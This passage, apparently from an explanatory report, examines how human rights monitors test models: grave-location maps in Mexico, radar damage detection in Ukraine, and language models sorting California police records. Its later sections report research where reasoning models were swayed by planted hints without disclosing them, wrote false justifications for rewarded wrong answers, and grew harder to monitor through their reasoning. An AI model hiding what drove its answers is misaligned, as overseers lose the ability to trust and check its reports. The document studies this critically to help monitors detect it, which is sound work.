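None of the experiments described here or in the previous section included human rights monitors, but some of the results probably apply to them. Crowdworkers earning about £9 an hour opened the documents when these were one click away, so analysts whose reputation depends on the finding would probably do so too. Software that displays the relevant passage beside each alert is therefore likely to work better than software that requires analysts to look for the file.

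Monitors may not catch as many errors as the participants did. The participants had two documents per claim, and the researchers told them to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Monitors often have hundreds of pages, and some of the documents may be forged. If a forged document supported a wrong answer from the model, checking the answer against it would not reveal the error, and easy access to the document would lead the analyst to the wrong conclusion faster.

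The researchers had also removed the names of the sources. Many participants complained about this, and some tried to guess a document's reliability from its style. Some found documents more credible when they contained statistics, even with no sign of where the numbers came from. This could favor an accused government, which can easily supply statistics, over a frightened witness, who usually can't.

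Monitors may put their own reviewers in the same position when they remove names to protect witnesses. They could reduce the problem by keeping a description that doesn't identify anyone, such as "eyewitness, interviewed in person by our staff three days after the attack". Outsiders still couldn't repeat the check the way fact-checkers want, but a monitor could publish the steps with identifying details removed and let a judge or an independent examiner follow every step in confidence.

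## Hidden graves in Mexico: from a random forest to a model that families can question

To test a model's prediction of where bodies lie, somebody has to go there and dig, whereas a fact-checker can test a model's answer by opening a document. More than 134,000 people are now missing in Mexico, according to The New Indian Express' *Using AI to help find Mexico's legions of missing children*, and most of the people searching for them are relatives. They push a metal rod into the soil and sniff the tip for decay. This is slow, so they need to know where to start.

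Researchers have built two models to help families find hidden graves. A black-box model from 2017 ranked whole municipalities. The other, published in 2022, maps a single state and is based on an idea about killers that can be stated in one sentence.

### A forest of decision trees

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit of statisticians in San Francisco, built the 2017 model with Data Cívica, a Mexican non-profit, and the human rights programme at Universidad Iberoamericana in Mexico City. The model estimated the probability that each municipality had a clandestine grave nobody had reported.

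In *New results for the identification of municipalities with clandestine graves in Mexico*, Meltis, Ruiz and Ball explain how the team labelled the data. A municipality got a 1 if the press had reported a grave there. One hundred municipalities got a 0 because the team judged, from what it knew of them, that they almost certainly had none. The rest got −1, meaning "unknown", and the model estimated the probability that each had a grave. The inputs described geography, population and violence. They included miles of paved highway and the proportion of teenagers in school, according to Pacific Standard's *All the Dead We Cannot See*.

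The model was a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. Rotterdam's welfare model also consisted of trees, but there each new tree corrected the errors of the earlier ones. In a random forest, training builds every tree separately, from a random sample of the labelled cases. At each branch the software considers a random few of the inputs and picks the question that best separates the cases with graves from those without. A common measure of how mixed a group is, called Gini impurity, is

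$$G = 2p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of the group with graves. It is 0 if all the municipalities are alike and 0.5 if they are evenly mixed.

Suppose 20 out of 40 municipalities have graves. Asking whether there were more than ten homicides last year splits them into a group of 22, of which 18 have graves, and a group of 18, of which 2 do. The average impurity falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A question about highways splits them into two groups of 20, with 12 and 8 graves, and impurity falls only to 0.48. The software therefore asks about homicides, then repeats the search within each group. The forest's final answer is the average over all $T$ trees:

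$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t(x)$$

Here $h_t(x)$ is the output of tree $t$ for municipality $x$. A single tree is unstable because changing a few municipalities in its sample can change the first question and everything below it. Averaging helps because errors that vary from tree to tree partly cancel out.

A forest of several hundred trees is as hard to read as Rotterdam's model. More highways might raise a municipality's probability in one tree and lower it in another. Software can list the inputs that mattered most overall, but that list wouldn't show why Apatzingán, in the state of Michoacán, had the highest probability for 2015, at 93 per cent. A mother who asks why her municipality ranks low can learn only that it doesn't much resemble the places where people have found graves.

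### No false positives among 100 quiet municipalities

HRDAG's *Locating Hidden Graves in Mexico*, from March 2017, claimed "no false positives and no false negatives" for a version of the model that used graves from 2013 and 2014. For 2015, the team trained the model on a random half of the labelled municipalities, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 1,000 times. Again there were no false positives, but the model did less well on municipalities with known graves, which it classified correctly "more than half the time".

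The absence of false positives is weak evidence of the model's accuracy. A false positive could arise only among the 100 municipalities that the team had chosen because graves seemed so unlikely there. If these were all peaceful, a rule that flagged every municipality with more than ten homicides a year would also have had no false positives. Violent municipalities without graves are harder to classify, but the test included none because the team had labelled them all "unknown".

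A hundred municipalities are also too few to reveal a small error rate. If the model wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of municipalities without graves, it would still get all 100 right about 60 per cent of the time, since $0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$. Repeating the split 1,000 times doesn't help, because it reuses the same 100 municipalities. If 2,000 of Mexico's roughly 2,450 municipalities were unlabelled and had no graves, the same error rate would produce ten false alarms. For 2016, the model gave only 13 municipalities without reported graves a probability of 65 per cent or more, so ten false alarms would be most of those 13.

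### What the prosecutors' records added

Better evidence came later in 2017, when the team obtained records of graves from state prosecutors for the same years. The model had not used these records, so the team could test its predictions against them. The records showed graves in several municipalities that had high scores but no press reports, including Lázaro Cárdenas in Michoacán, San Fernando in Tamaulipas and Nogales in Sonora.

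Meltis and colleagues concluded that they had "proved that our model works", which overstates their evidence. They gave examples of successful predictions but did not count how many high-scoring municipalities had graves in the records, or how many low-scoring ones did. They also did not compare the random forest with a plain list of the most violent municipalities. Patrick Ball, the HRDAG statistician who worked on the model, told Pacific Standard that "people know where the violence is", so such a list might have done nearly as well.

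On its project page, *Mexico*, HRDAG treats the discovery of a grave in a high-scoring municipality as confirmation that the model works. If nobody finds one, HRDAG suggests that a more intensive search might. Each statement is reasonable, since a failed search doesn't prove that there is no grave, but together they mean that no search result in a high-scoring municipality can count against the model. HRDAG could have avoided this by deciding in advance how much unsuccessful searching would count as a failed prediction.

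The labels have a further problem, because they record graves that somebody found and reported. What the model can learn from them is closer to

$$P(\text{reported grave}) = P(\text{grave}) \times P(\text{report} \mid \text{grave})$$

Suppose two municipalities each have an 80 per cent chance of containing a grave. In one, the press would report a grave three times out of four. In the other, where gangs kill journalists, it would do so one time out of four. The chances of a reported grave are then 60 and 20 per cent. A random forest trained on press reports may rank the second municipality far too low if the model's inputs reflect the difference in reporting.

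Ball knows that people who report graves risk being killed. He presents the model as a way around this, saying "There's no witness you can kill to silence a machine-learning model." But the model learned from what witnesses and reporters had already made public, so silencing them can still lower its scores. Official records only partly fill the gap. Vocero reported in 2021 that prosecutors in Guanajuato, Querétaro, Yucatán and Chiapas had denied having any record of clandestine graves when researchers asked.

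The model was still useful for advocacy. Relatives in one border state used its results to persuade local prosecutors to investigate, and a ranked list from an independent group may be enough for that. But the model was of little use to someone searching the ground with a rod, because some municipalities are enormous. Meltis and colleagues acknowledged this and asked families, journalists and forensic teams for details about terrain, roads and rivers, so that later versions could narrow the search.

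### Quick to reach and hard to see

The later map starts with what someone needs in order to hide a body, which is a place that people can reach quickly from a town but can't easily see from a road. In *Potential distribution of clandestine graves in Guerrero using geospatial analysis and modelling*, Silván-Cárdenas, Alegre-Mondragón and González-Zuccolotto (2019) named such places "clandestine space". The three researchers, who work at the Mexican public research institute CentroGeo, developed the idea in Guerrero, the southern state where 43 students from a college in Ayotzinapa disappeared in 2014. The search for the students uncovered more than a hundred graves around the city of Iguala.

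To measure access, the software divides the land into cells 30 metres wide and works out how long it takes to cross a metre of each:

$$f_i = \frac{1}{v_i \cos\varphi_i}, \qquad v_{\text{walk}} = 5\,(1-\alpha_i) \text{ km/h}$$

Here $v_i$ is the speed in cell $i$ and $\varphi_i$ is the slope. On a road, the speed is the legal limit. Elsewhere people have to walk, and vegetation, which covers a fraction $\alpha_i$ of the cell, slows them down. The software then finds the quickest route to each cell from the nearest urban area and adds up the times.

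At 60 kilometres an hour on flat ground, a car crosses a cell in 1.8 seconds. Someone walking where vegetation covers half the ground needs 43 seconds, or 50 on a slope of 30 degrees. A spot ten kilometres out of town by road and another 300 metres on foot through such vegetation is about 17 minutes away. Each extra 300 metres on foot adds seven minutes, so the areas that can be reached quickly lie close to the roads.

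Visibility is the share of nearby road points from which a person could see the cell:

$$\text{Vis}_i = (1-\alpha_i)\,\frac{\text{road points within 5 km that have a line of sight to } i}{\text{all road points within 5 km of } i}$$

The software checks each line of sight against a terrain model. If 50 of the 200 road points near a hollow have a line of sight to it, and vegetation covers 40 per cent of the hollow, its visibility is $0.25 \times 0.6$, or 15 per cent. Checking all 1.2 million points in the Guerrero road data would have taken an ordinary computer more than two years. The researchers used a random sample of up to 100,000, which took about a day.

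The computation is large, but a person can check its inputs. The Guerrero map used elevation data from 2000 and tree cover from 2010. A farmer who knows that loggers have since cleared a hillside can say that the map overstates how well hidden it is, and the researchers can correct that cell. He can also point out that the formula ignores walls and buildings, so a yard behind a high wall counts as visible if the terrain is open. Relatives who have heard that a gang buried people inside a house would know not to rely on the map there.

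### From 52 graves to 160

Amnesty International's *Finding Clandestine Graves* describes how CentroGeo, Data Cívica, Universidad Iberoamericana and others applied the idea to Baja California, in the far north-west. State prosecutors supplied data on 144 graves they had recorded between 2009 and 2021, but only 52 had coordinates. A year later, Amnesty International's *On the Path to Proving Our Model* reported an updated analysis with 160 verified locations.

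| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Graves with usable coordinates | 52 | 160 |
| Graves in clandestine space | 41 (79%) | 144 (90%) |
| Share of the state that is clandestine space | 32% | 17.2% |
| Graves found there, compared with chance | 2.5 times | 5.2 times |

The last row shows the share of graves divided by the share of territory. If killers had chosen sites at random, this ratio would be close to 1.

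The rise from 2.5 to 5.2 is ambiguous evidence of progress, because the 160 graves apparently include the original 52 and the researchers used the new data to narrow the search areas. A zone adjusted to fit known graves will tend to contain them. A more convincing test would have kept the 2022 zone unchanged and counted how many of the 108 new graves fell inside it. Chance alone would have put about 35 there.

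Beating chance is also easy in a state where 94 per cent of people live in urban areas. A map of everywhere close to a town might do almost as well without any calculation of visibility. CentroGeo has since tested this kind of alternative in *Assessing geospatial models to explain the occurrence of clandestine graves in Mexico* (Silván-Cárdenas, Alegre-Mondragón and Silva-Arias, 2024), which compared 30 map layers across ten states. At a range of cut-offs, it compared the share of graves each layer captured with the share of territory the layer marked. Travel time from urban streets was the most important variable, followed by the brightness of lights at night and population density. The visibility index was less closely related to graves than the theory implied.

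So half of the original idea is in doubt, and CentroGeo could discover this because the model treats access and visibility separately. Researchers can also remove an input from a random forest and retrain it, but if other inputs carry similar information, the trees will use those instead and the score may hardly change.

Anyone who can read a map can also challenge the distances used in the 2022 method. Known graves lay on average 7 kilometres from their nearest neighbour, compared with an expected 16 if they were scattered at random. From a further test of clustering, the team inferred that new graves might lie 18 to 28 kilometres from known ones, and drew rings at those distances. It seems odd to start looking at 18 kilometres when the nearest known grave is typically 7 kilometres away. The rings also leave out the ground beside a known grave unless it falls in the ring around another one.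 In 2023 the team stopped using one distance for the whole state, because no such clear pattern had emerged elsewhere, and calculated separate distances of 21 to 43 kilometres for four clusters.

The researchers also tried to detect burials by looking for greener plants. A human body contains about 2.6 kilograms of nitrogen, which fertilises the soil as the body decomposes. But the free satellite images have pixels 10 metres wide, so a grave of three square metres fills only 3 per cent of one. Amnesty therefore limits this method to burials of several dozen people, and warns that farm fertiliser and running water can produce the same signal.

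### Graves found where people look

Amnesty cautions that the authorities may be finding only the kinds of graves they can observe, such as those near cities. In a hypothetical state, 100 graves are near roads and 100 are in remote country, and the land near roads makes up 20 per cent of the state's area. The authorities find 40 of the graves near roads and 5 of the others. In their data, 89 per cent of graves are near roads, which is 4.4 times the share expected by chance, while the true figures are 50 per cent and 2.5 times.

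The Guerrero data offer slight evidence of this bias because they include places where federal investigators found nothing. Of 423 suspected graves, 142 held human remains and 281 did not.

| | Graves | Sites without remains |
|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour from a town | 94% | 94% |
| Visibility below 50% | 92% | 86% |

The two measures describe the empty sites almost as well as the graves. Silván-Cárdenas and colleagues correctly answer that nobody should expect a grave at every hidden, accessible spot. A map that can't distinguish one roadside hollow from the next can still save time by ruling out remote mountains. But if searchers mostly visit places within an hour of a town, they will mostly find graves there. Witness statements led investigators to most of the graves around Iguala, so graves with no living witness willing to talk are probably missing from the data too.

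Using the map could make the bias worse. Families who follow it will find graves in clandestine space, the next version will include those graves, and its figures will look even better. To prevent this, a brigade could spend some of its days outside the marked areas, though it would be hard to ask parents to dig where they have less hope of finding a grave.

### Two graves in fifteen days

In April 2023, three groups of families and more than 100 volunteers searched all seven municipalities of Baja California for 15 days. The researchers gave them the outlines of the areas the model had marked. Amnesty reports two discoveries of clandestine graves "using our model's input".

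Finding these two graves mattered to the families. It is also better evidence for the map than any percentage calculated from old graves, because nobody knew about these two when the researchers drew it. But Amnesty doesn't report how many places the brigade searched inside and outside the marked areas. Brigades also bring their own information, including testimony, which might have led them to the same spots. Even if the brigade had searched 20 sites inside and 20 outside, chance alone would put both finds inside about one time in four.

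A proper comparison would require searching many sites. If one in ten searches inside the marked areas finds a grave, and one in 50 outside them, a brigade would need about 137 sites of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, by the formula used earlier for an office trial of explanations. As an easier start, every brigade could record where it searched, why it chose the place, how long it spent and what it found, including searches that found nothing. Several years of such records could show whether the map helps, though not as reliably as a randomised trial.

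Field evidence does not seem to have grown much since. Researchers presented the method at a summit in Geneva in 2026, and Vanguardia's *¿Es posible predecir fosas clandestinas en México?* reports the same 144 graves out of 160 and the same two finds. In Jalisco, a project that began in 2023 buries pigs in the ways cartels bury people, to learn what satellites and ground sensors can detect. The Independent's *How high-tech tools, and pigs, could help in the search* (2025) reports that one of the project's leaders, José Luis Silván of CentroGeo, expected to wait at least three more years to find out how well the technology works. Derek Congram, a forensic anthropologist whose work inspired the project, told the newspaper that "ninety percent of searches are resolved with a good witness and digging".

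Other new tools in Mexico help identify people rather than locate graves. *Rebuilding faces and identifying tattoos, AI joins the search for the missing* (Esquivel, 2026) describes one that works with tattoos. Universidad Iberoamericana's human rights programme also belongs to a consortium, formed in October 2025, on the ethical use of AI in searches for missing people.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

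The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would probably prefer the map to the random forest. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should build models that are interpretable from the start, because adding explanations to black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do serious harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says more bluntly that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box, and that most people who use machine learning never even try to build an interpretable model. Its example is the California wildfires of 2018, when Google replaced the US environmental agency's air quality index with a private company's black box.

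The argument is plausible for data like the table of Mexican municipalities. As the first section showed, many different models can fit the same data equally well, and one of them may be simple. But researchers have to test in each case whether a simple model predicts as well, because Lipton's warning against giving up predictive power also applies to the search for graves.

Comparing the two Mexican models can't settle the question, because one ranks municipalities and the other marks small patches of land. Researchers could instead train a forest on the same patches, have each model mark 17 per cent of the state, and count the new graves inside each marked area. If the map captured 90 per cent of 160 graves and the forest 93 per cent, the difference would be about five graves. Some families would surely accept an unreadable model to find those five. The Baja California team said in 2022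 that it was adding a random forest to narrow its search areas, so it didn't treat the two approaches as rivals.

People can also miss the faults of a model they can read. Those who could see the formula for apartment prices corrected its worst mistake less than those who couldn't, and Amsterdam's readable welfare model still proved biased in its pilot. The simplicity of the clandestine-space map made tests easier to design, but the map improved because researchers ran those tests, checking its parts against more graves.

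Families need a model's reasons most when they decide where not to search. Nobody digs in the places that the model ranks low, so its mistakes there go unnoticed. Even where families do dig, an empty hole is little evidence about the ground ten metres away. Reasons usually matter less when a model only supplies leads, but these leads are hard to check, and following a wrong one is dangerous because families often walk through cartel territory to do it.

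### A statistical test for bombed buildings

War damage offers another case where a simple calculation competes with more complicated models. Radar satellites send out pulses and record the strength of the echo, even at night or through cloud. When a building collapses, its echo usually changes. *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* (2024) mentions a method that looks for such changes with a t-test, a standard statistical test, on each pixel of the free images from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites. In a common form, the test is

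$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{after}} - \bar{x}_{\text{before}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_{\text{before}}^2}{n_{\text{before}}} + \dfrac{s_{\text{after}}^2}{n_{\text{after}}}}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average echo, $s$ is its usual variation and $n$ is the number of images.

Suppose the echoes from an apartment block and a field both fall by 2 decibels after an attack, based on 30 images from before and 10 from after. The block's echo normally varies by 1 decibel and the field's by 3. The size of $t$ is 5.5 for the block and 1.8 for the field, so only the block stands out. Like the vegetation index in the Darfur investigations, the test is simple enough for a witness to explain and an opponent to recalculate.

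The test detects change from any cause, so demolition work could trigger it as easily as a missile strike. At this resolution, a city of ten by ten kilometres has a million pixels, so a threshold that only one undamaged pixel in 1,000 exceeds would still produce about 1,000 false alarms. Looking only at pixels that contain buildings, or requiring several neighbouring pixels to change together, would remove many of them.

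The Ukrainian tool uses a random forest trained on damage labels from UNOSAT, the UN's satellite analysis centre. It combines the results with building outlines to estimate the damage to each one. An earlier attempt with hand-designed features reached only 58 per cent accuracy on UNOSAT's labels around Kyiv, so human-designed inputs don't guarantee good results. To choose between the t-test, the forest and a neural network, a monitor could run all three on a city not used to train any of them and compare their errors at the same number of alerts. If the t-test missed only a few more damaged buildings than the others, it would be the easiest to defend in court.

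## Police files in California: language models that can state reasons for their answers

The radar test for bombed buildings works on numbers, but much of what monitors collect is text. Many monitors now sort it with large language models, which learn to predict the next word from vast amounts of writing and can reply fluently to almost any question. Unlike the models used in Darfur, Rotterdam and Mexico, a large language model can give a reason in plain English when a monitor asks why it labelled a police file as a shooting.

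One of the largest collections of this kind is in California. The state's Right to Know Act of 2018 gave the public access to records of police shootings, other serious uses of force and some kinds of misconduct. Journalists and their partners have requested these records from nearly 700 agencies, and in August 2025 they opened a searchable database, the Police Records Access Project. Stanford University (2025), one of the partners, reported that it held 1.5 million pages on about 12,000 cases. HRDAG, which built the 2017 model of Mexican graves, also worked on the database, and its *Pulling Back the Curtain on LLMs & Policing Data* (2025) reports over 15,000 incidents. Neither account explains the difference, though the public site withholds some files.

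### Sorting a million pages

The files arrived without useful labels. A single death can produce a police report, an internal investigation and a coroner's report, sometimes from different agencies. HRDAG used language models to pull out dates, names and places, and to group the files that described the same event. It also used the models to search for home addresses, Social Security numbers and other details that the agencies should have removed.

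Grouping errors can make the count of incidents too high or too low. If a model misreads the date on a coroner's report, one death may appear as two incidents. If it merges two shootings by the same department in the same week, one of them disappears from the count. HRDAG's *How LLMs Made the Police Records Access Project Possible* (2025) describes "continuous manual supervision" of this step. But according to Current's *How AI-assisted workflows are unlocking California police records*, written by managers at the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, staff group the documents themselves. People and models probably shared the work, but the accounts do not make clear who would have caught a wrongly merged case.

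Language models have less influence over what a search returns. The Police Records Access Project explains on its website that a search finds only documents containing the user's exact words, so a search for "taser" misses a report that only uses the term "electronic control weapon". The models do affect the order of the results. Officers list pepper spray among their equipment in nearly every report, so HRDAG ranks the results by model-written summaries, which are more likely to mention pepper spray if somebody used it. A bad summary can move a relevant file down the list but can't remove it.

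### Opposite choices in California and Louisiana

To test the models, staff read cases from every year and every type of agency, recorded the dates and case types themselves, and compared their notes with the models' output. HRDAG put precision before recall because publishing incorrect facts would have serious consequences, according to its *Millions of Pages of Police Use-of-Force Files Available through New Searchable Database*. The team revised its method and labelled more files until the results met its threshold. HRDAG's accounts do not state the threshold or the precision the models reached.

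Repeated revision can make a test score look too good, as can the choice among 40 networks in the Darfur project. A final sample that nobody had used for revisions would give a fairer figure. HRDAG may have drawn one, since it kept labelling new files, but its accounts don't mention one.

Staff also read every case that the models classified as misconduct. This removes false alarms but misses misconduct that the models put in another category. To find records that agencies never sent, the project compares its cases with the incidents that agencies report to the state's Department of Justice. It has found thousands of additional cases this way.

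In Louisiana, HRDAG put recall first. It worked with the Innocence Project New Orleans to find the names of police officers in the files of people who had been wrongly convicted. Ibrahim and Shah, in *Using large language models for structured information extraction*, explain that they could remove many false names later by comparing the results with a state database of officers, but could never recover a name that the model had missed. They therefore scored each version of the system with a measure that gives recall more weight than precision:

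$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 2$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. For comparison, they also ran a simple pattern search that looked for titles such as "Detective" followed by a name. The GPT-4 rows show the settings with the highest score:

| Documents | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police reports | Pattern search | 85% | 52% |
| Police reports | GPT-4 | 98% | 84% |
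| Court transcripts | Pattern search | 87% | 43% |
| Court transcripts | GPT-4 | 56% | 92% |

GPT-4 found far more names, but 27 of the 61 it returned from the transcripts were wrong. Checking names against the state database would remove many of these, but a witness with the same name as an officer could still get through. The GPT-4 figures also come from only five police reports and four transcripts. In another run on police reports, with a different randomness setting, precision was 52 per cent instead of 98. That run had 66 real names to find and the first had 125, so the files or the counting apparently differed too.

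Ibrahim and Passmore (2024), in *Improving LLM-driven information extraction*, compared commercial models with open models that an organisation can run on its own computers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the US company Anthropic, found 93 per cent of the names when it read the files page by page, and the cheaper Claude 3 Haiku found 91 per cent. Two versions of Mixtral, an open model, found 76 and 69 per cent, but a monitor using Mixtral would not have to send confidential files to a company's servers. Newer models have overtaken all four, so the size of the gap is out of date. Smaller models also sometimes returned hundreds of false names, so the share of names found is a poor basis on its own for choosing a model.

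### Reviewers who saw the model's reason

The California team has since added a written reason to its review process. *Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely* (Andrews, 2026) describes a search for the notices that tell officers they are under investigation. These notices are valuable because they show when a case began and list the original allegations, but they are often buried in long scanned files.

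GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from OpenAI, labelled a selection of pages. A reviewer then saw each label, the model's confidence and a reason, such as "addressed to the officer; references an internal investigation", followed by the text of the page. Reviewers judged 88 per cent of the labels correct, 7 per cent wrong and 5 per cent unclear.

These figures may understate the model's error rate. The reviewers saw the model's label before judging each page, and in the controlled experiments described earlier, people who saw a model's answer accepted many of its mistakes. If the reviewers overlooked one wrong label in three, the true error rate was 10.5 per cent instead of 7. They could instead have judged each page before seeing the label.

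A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reviewed pages using both each page's text and image. It agreed with the human reviewers on about 91.5 per cent of some 460 pages, but was roughly three times as likely as they were to call a borderline page a notice. Andrews documented this bias but did not correct it.

The model that finally searches the whole collection is a much simpler logistic regression, like the weighted sum in the first section, and fits in a one-megabyte file. Anyone can read its weights, such as +1.53 for phrases like "you are the subject" and −1.27 for phrases like "you are a witness". A random forest and a gradient boosting machine were about equally good across all thresholds, so the team lost little or no performance by using a readable model. This supports Rudin's argument for interpretable models, at least for a narrow task with distinctive wording.

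On 462 pages that people had checked, the classifier found 93 per cent of the notices with 73 per cent precision. No page that scored below 0.1 was a notice, so Andrews suggests that a pipeline could reject such pages automatically. In the full collection of about 2.8 million pages, 91.4 per cent score below 0.1.

The test is too small to show that this is safe. Judging from its error rates, about 353 of the 462 pages were not notices. Even if all 353 had scored below 0.1 and were a random sample of such pages, finding no errors among them would put the usual upper limit on the error rate at about three divided by the sample size, or 0.85 per cent, which would allow for almost 22,000 missed notices. The real number is probably far lower, since most pages look nothing like a notice, but the team would need to check a random sample of low-scoring pages to find out. Andrews acknowledges that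 the labelled pages were not a random sample of the collection.

### Suggestions that people accept or correct

HURIDOCS, a non-profit that builds documentation software for human rights groups, also relies on people to review what its models produce. More than 400 organisations and projects use its platform, Uwazi. In *AI for Human Rights*, Ingleton, the organisation's executive director, lists tools that extract names and dates, divide documents into parts and translate text, and says that humans stay in the loop at all times.

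One tool suggests topic labels for legal documents in CYRILLA, a database on digital rights. Adding and labeling one document used to take a researcher between 30 minutes and three hours, according to HURIDOCS's *Machine learning for accessible human rights information*. The same brochure reports that updating a database of UN recommendations now takes a week instead of two or three months. It doesn't report how many of the suggestions were right or how many wrong ones people accepted.

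HURIDOCS's *Using machine learning in Uwazi to support human rights documentation work* explains that the system learns from its users' input, so those wrong acceptances would matter more than usual. If a busy researcher accepts a wrong label, the label can become an example for the next round of training and make the same mistake more likely. An organisation could watch for this by asking a second person to label some documents without seeing the suggestions. Translation is harder to check, because the reviewer has to read both languages.

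### A reason is more generated text

A language model produces its reason in the same way as its answer, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Let $x$ be a police file, $a$ the model's answer and $r$ its reason. If the model answers first, the probability of a particular answer and reason is

$$P(a, r \mid x) = P(a \mid x)\;P(r \mid x, a)$$

The first factor does not contain $r$, so the reason cannot have affected the answer. The model generates a reason to follow whatever answer is already there, including a wrong one. Many newer models instead write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought:

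$$P(r, a \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\;P(a \mid x, r)$$

Here the reasoning can affect the answer, but the model still has the whole file available and might give the same answer after very different reasoning. To test this, researchers have inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that models varied widely in how much they depended on the written steps, and that the reasoning seemed less faithful in larger, more capable models.

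A written reason therefore differs from the explanations in earlier sections. LIME and SHAP can mislead, but they calculate their results from the model's scores on altered inputs. A language model writes its reason without any such measurement. That reason is closer to the human-sounding explanations in Lipton's game example.

Any caseworker can read a written reason and check the facts in it. If GPT-4o-mini's reason is that a memo is addressed to the officer, the caseworker can look at the memo to see whether it is. A false reason casts doubt on the label, but even when the reason is true, the label may have depended on something else, such as the layout of the heading.

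### Planting a hint to see whether the reasoning mentions it

Nobody can fully list what led a model to an answer, so researchers test its stated reasons by introducing one influence themselves. They add a cue to a question, and if the cue changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) describes this method, which follows 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues. Turpin and colleagues found that cues such as an expert's supposed answer swayed models without appearing in their reasoning.

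Researchers at Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 with models trained to reason at length. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that when the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

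In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open models. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with six different hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another to a stolen answer key. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for the worst of the 12 models to 90 per cent for the best, and size made little difference. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6 per cent overall. For the professor hint, Claude's judgements gave 54 per cent and the second procedure gave 97 per cent, probably because a keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas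 Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. A keyword search would count "The professor chose B, but I'll work it out myself" as an acknowledgement, but Claude might not.

In a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the information. But the instructions asked the models to select exactly one answer, so many final answers may have been too short to include reasons. Either way, a monitor that saves only a model's final answers would lose most of this evidence.

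The rates also depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 75 per cent of the hints in Young's study, almost twice the 2025 figure, but Young's hints were more explicit. Some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, which would make the models look less faithful than they were. Exame also describes a July 2026 paper by Zaman and Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were classed as faithful by other measures, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete but not invented.

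These rates don't show how often a model's reasons are faithful on police files, but a monitoring organisation can run the same kind of test on those files. Suppose that some files open with a letter in which the department calls the shooting justified. The organisation runs 100 of these files with and without the letter, and the model's classification changes in 20 of them. If the model's reasons mention the letter in only five of those 20, the organisation has learned that the letter affects the classification and that the reasons usually don't disclose this. It could then remove such letters before classification. The test only requires querying the model, so it also works with commercial models.

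Newer models may not give more informative reasons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, states that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later, Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reported on two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. The OpenAI study calls these measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. This research is about detecting harmful behaviour by models, so it is only indirect evidence about sorting documents.

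### What researchers can see inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can sometimes show directly that its stated reasoning is false. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes a study in which Anthropic traced how parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced one another as it produced an answer. The trace showed that in some cases the model had made up plausible steps to support an answer it had been given, which the written text did not reveal.

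Such methods require a model's weights and the values it computes along the way, so a monitoring organisation can't apply them to a commercial model when the company normally returns only text. With an open model the organisation would have both, but it would also need specialists and powerful computers. HRDAG relied on donated Microsoft computing credits for the California project. Its data scientist Tarak Shah said that accountability groups, even together, don't have enough computing power to work without such corporate help.

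### Reading the reason, opening the passage or auditing a sample

A monitor can check a model's output without access to its internals. Suppose a model dates a shooting to 4 February and gives as its reason that this date appears at the top of the report. An analyst who opens the page sees that the date is there, but that it is the day the department filed the report, two days after the shooting. If she checks a random sample of entries against the full files, she can also estimate how often the model makes mistakes like this.

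The table compares these checks for a database of 15,000 entries. The times are invented, based on 10 seconds to read a reason, two minutes to open a passage and 20 minutes to read a file.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every stated reason | Reasons that make no sense or contradict the entry | Wrong entries with plausible reasons | 42 hours |
| Open every cited passage | Passages that don't exist or don't support the entry | Contrary evidence elsewhere in the file | 500 hours |
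| Audit 300 random entries | The approximate error rate | Most of the individual errors | 100 hours |

Reading the reasons is quick, but it is the weakest check and may discourage people from opening the documents, as in the fact-checking experiment. Opening the passage is worth the time when an entry accuses a named officer, because a single error could do serious harm. Only the audit gives an error rate. It works even if every reason the model wrote was unfaithful, and a witness could cite the result when explaining the software to a court, as expected under the Berkeley Protocol.

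### What 9 errors in 300 entries can tell a monitor

Suppose that the auditors find 9 wrong entries in a random sample of 300. The estimated error rate is 3 per cent, so precision is 97 per cent. Another sample of 300 would probably contain a different number of errors, and a confidence interval shows how much that matters. A common formula, the Wilson interval, works well when errors are rare:

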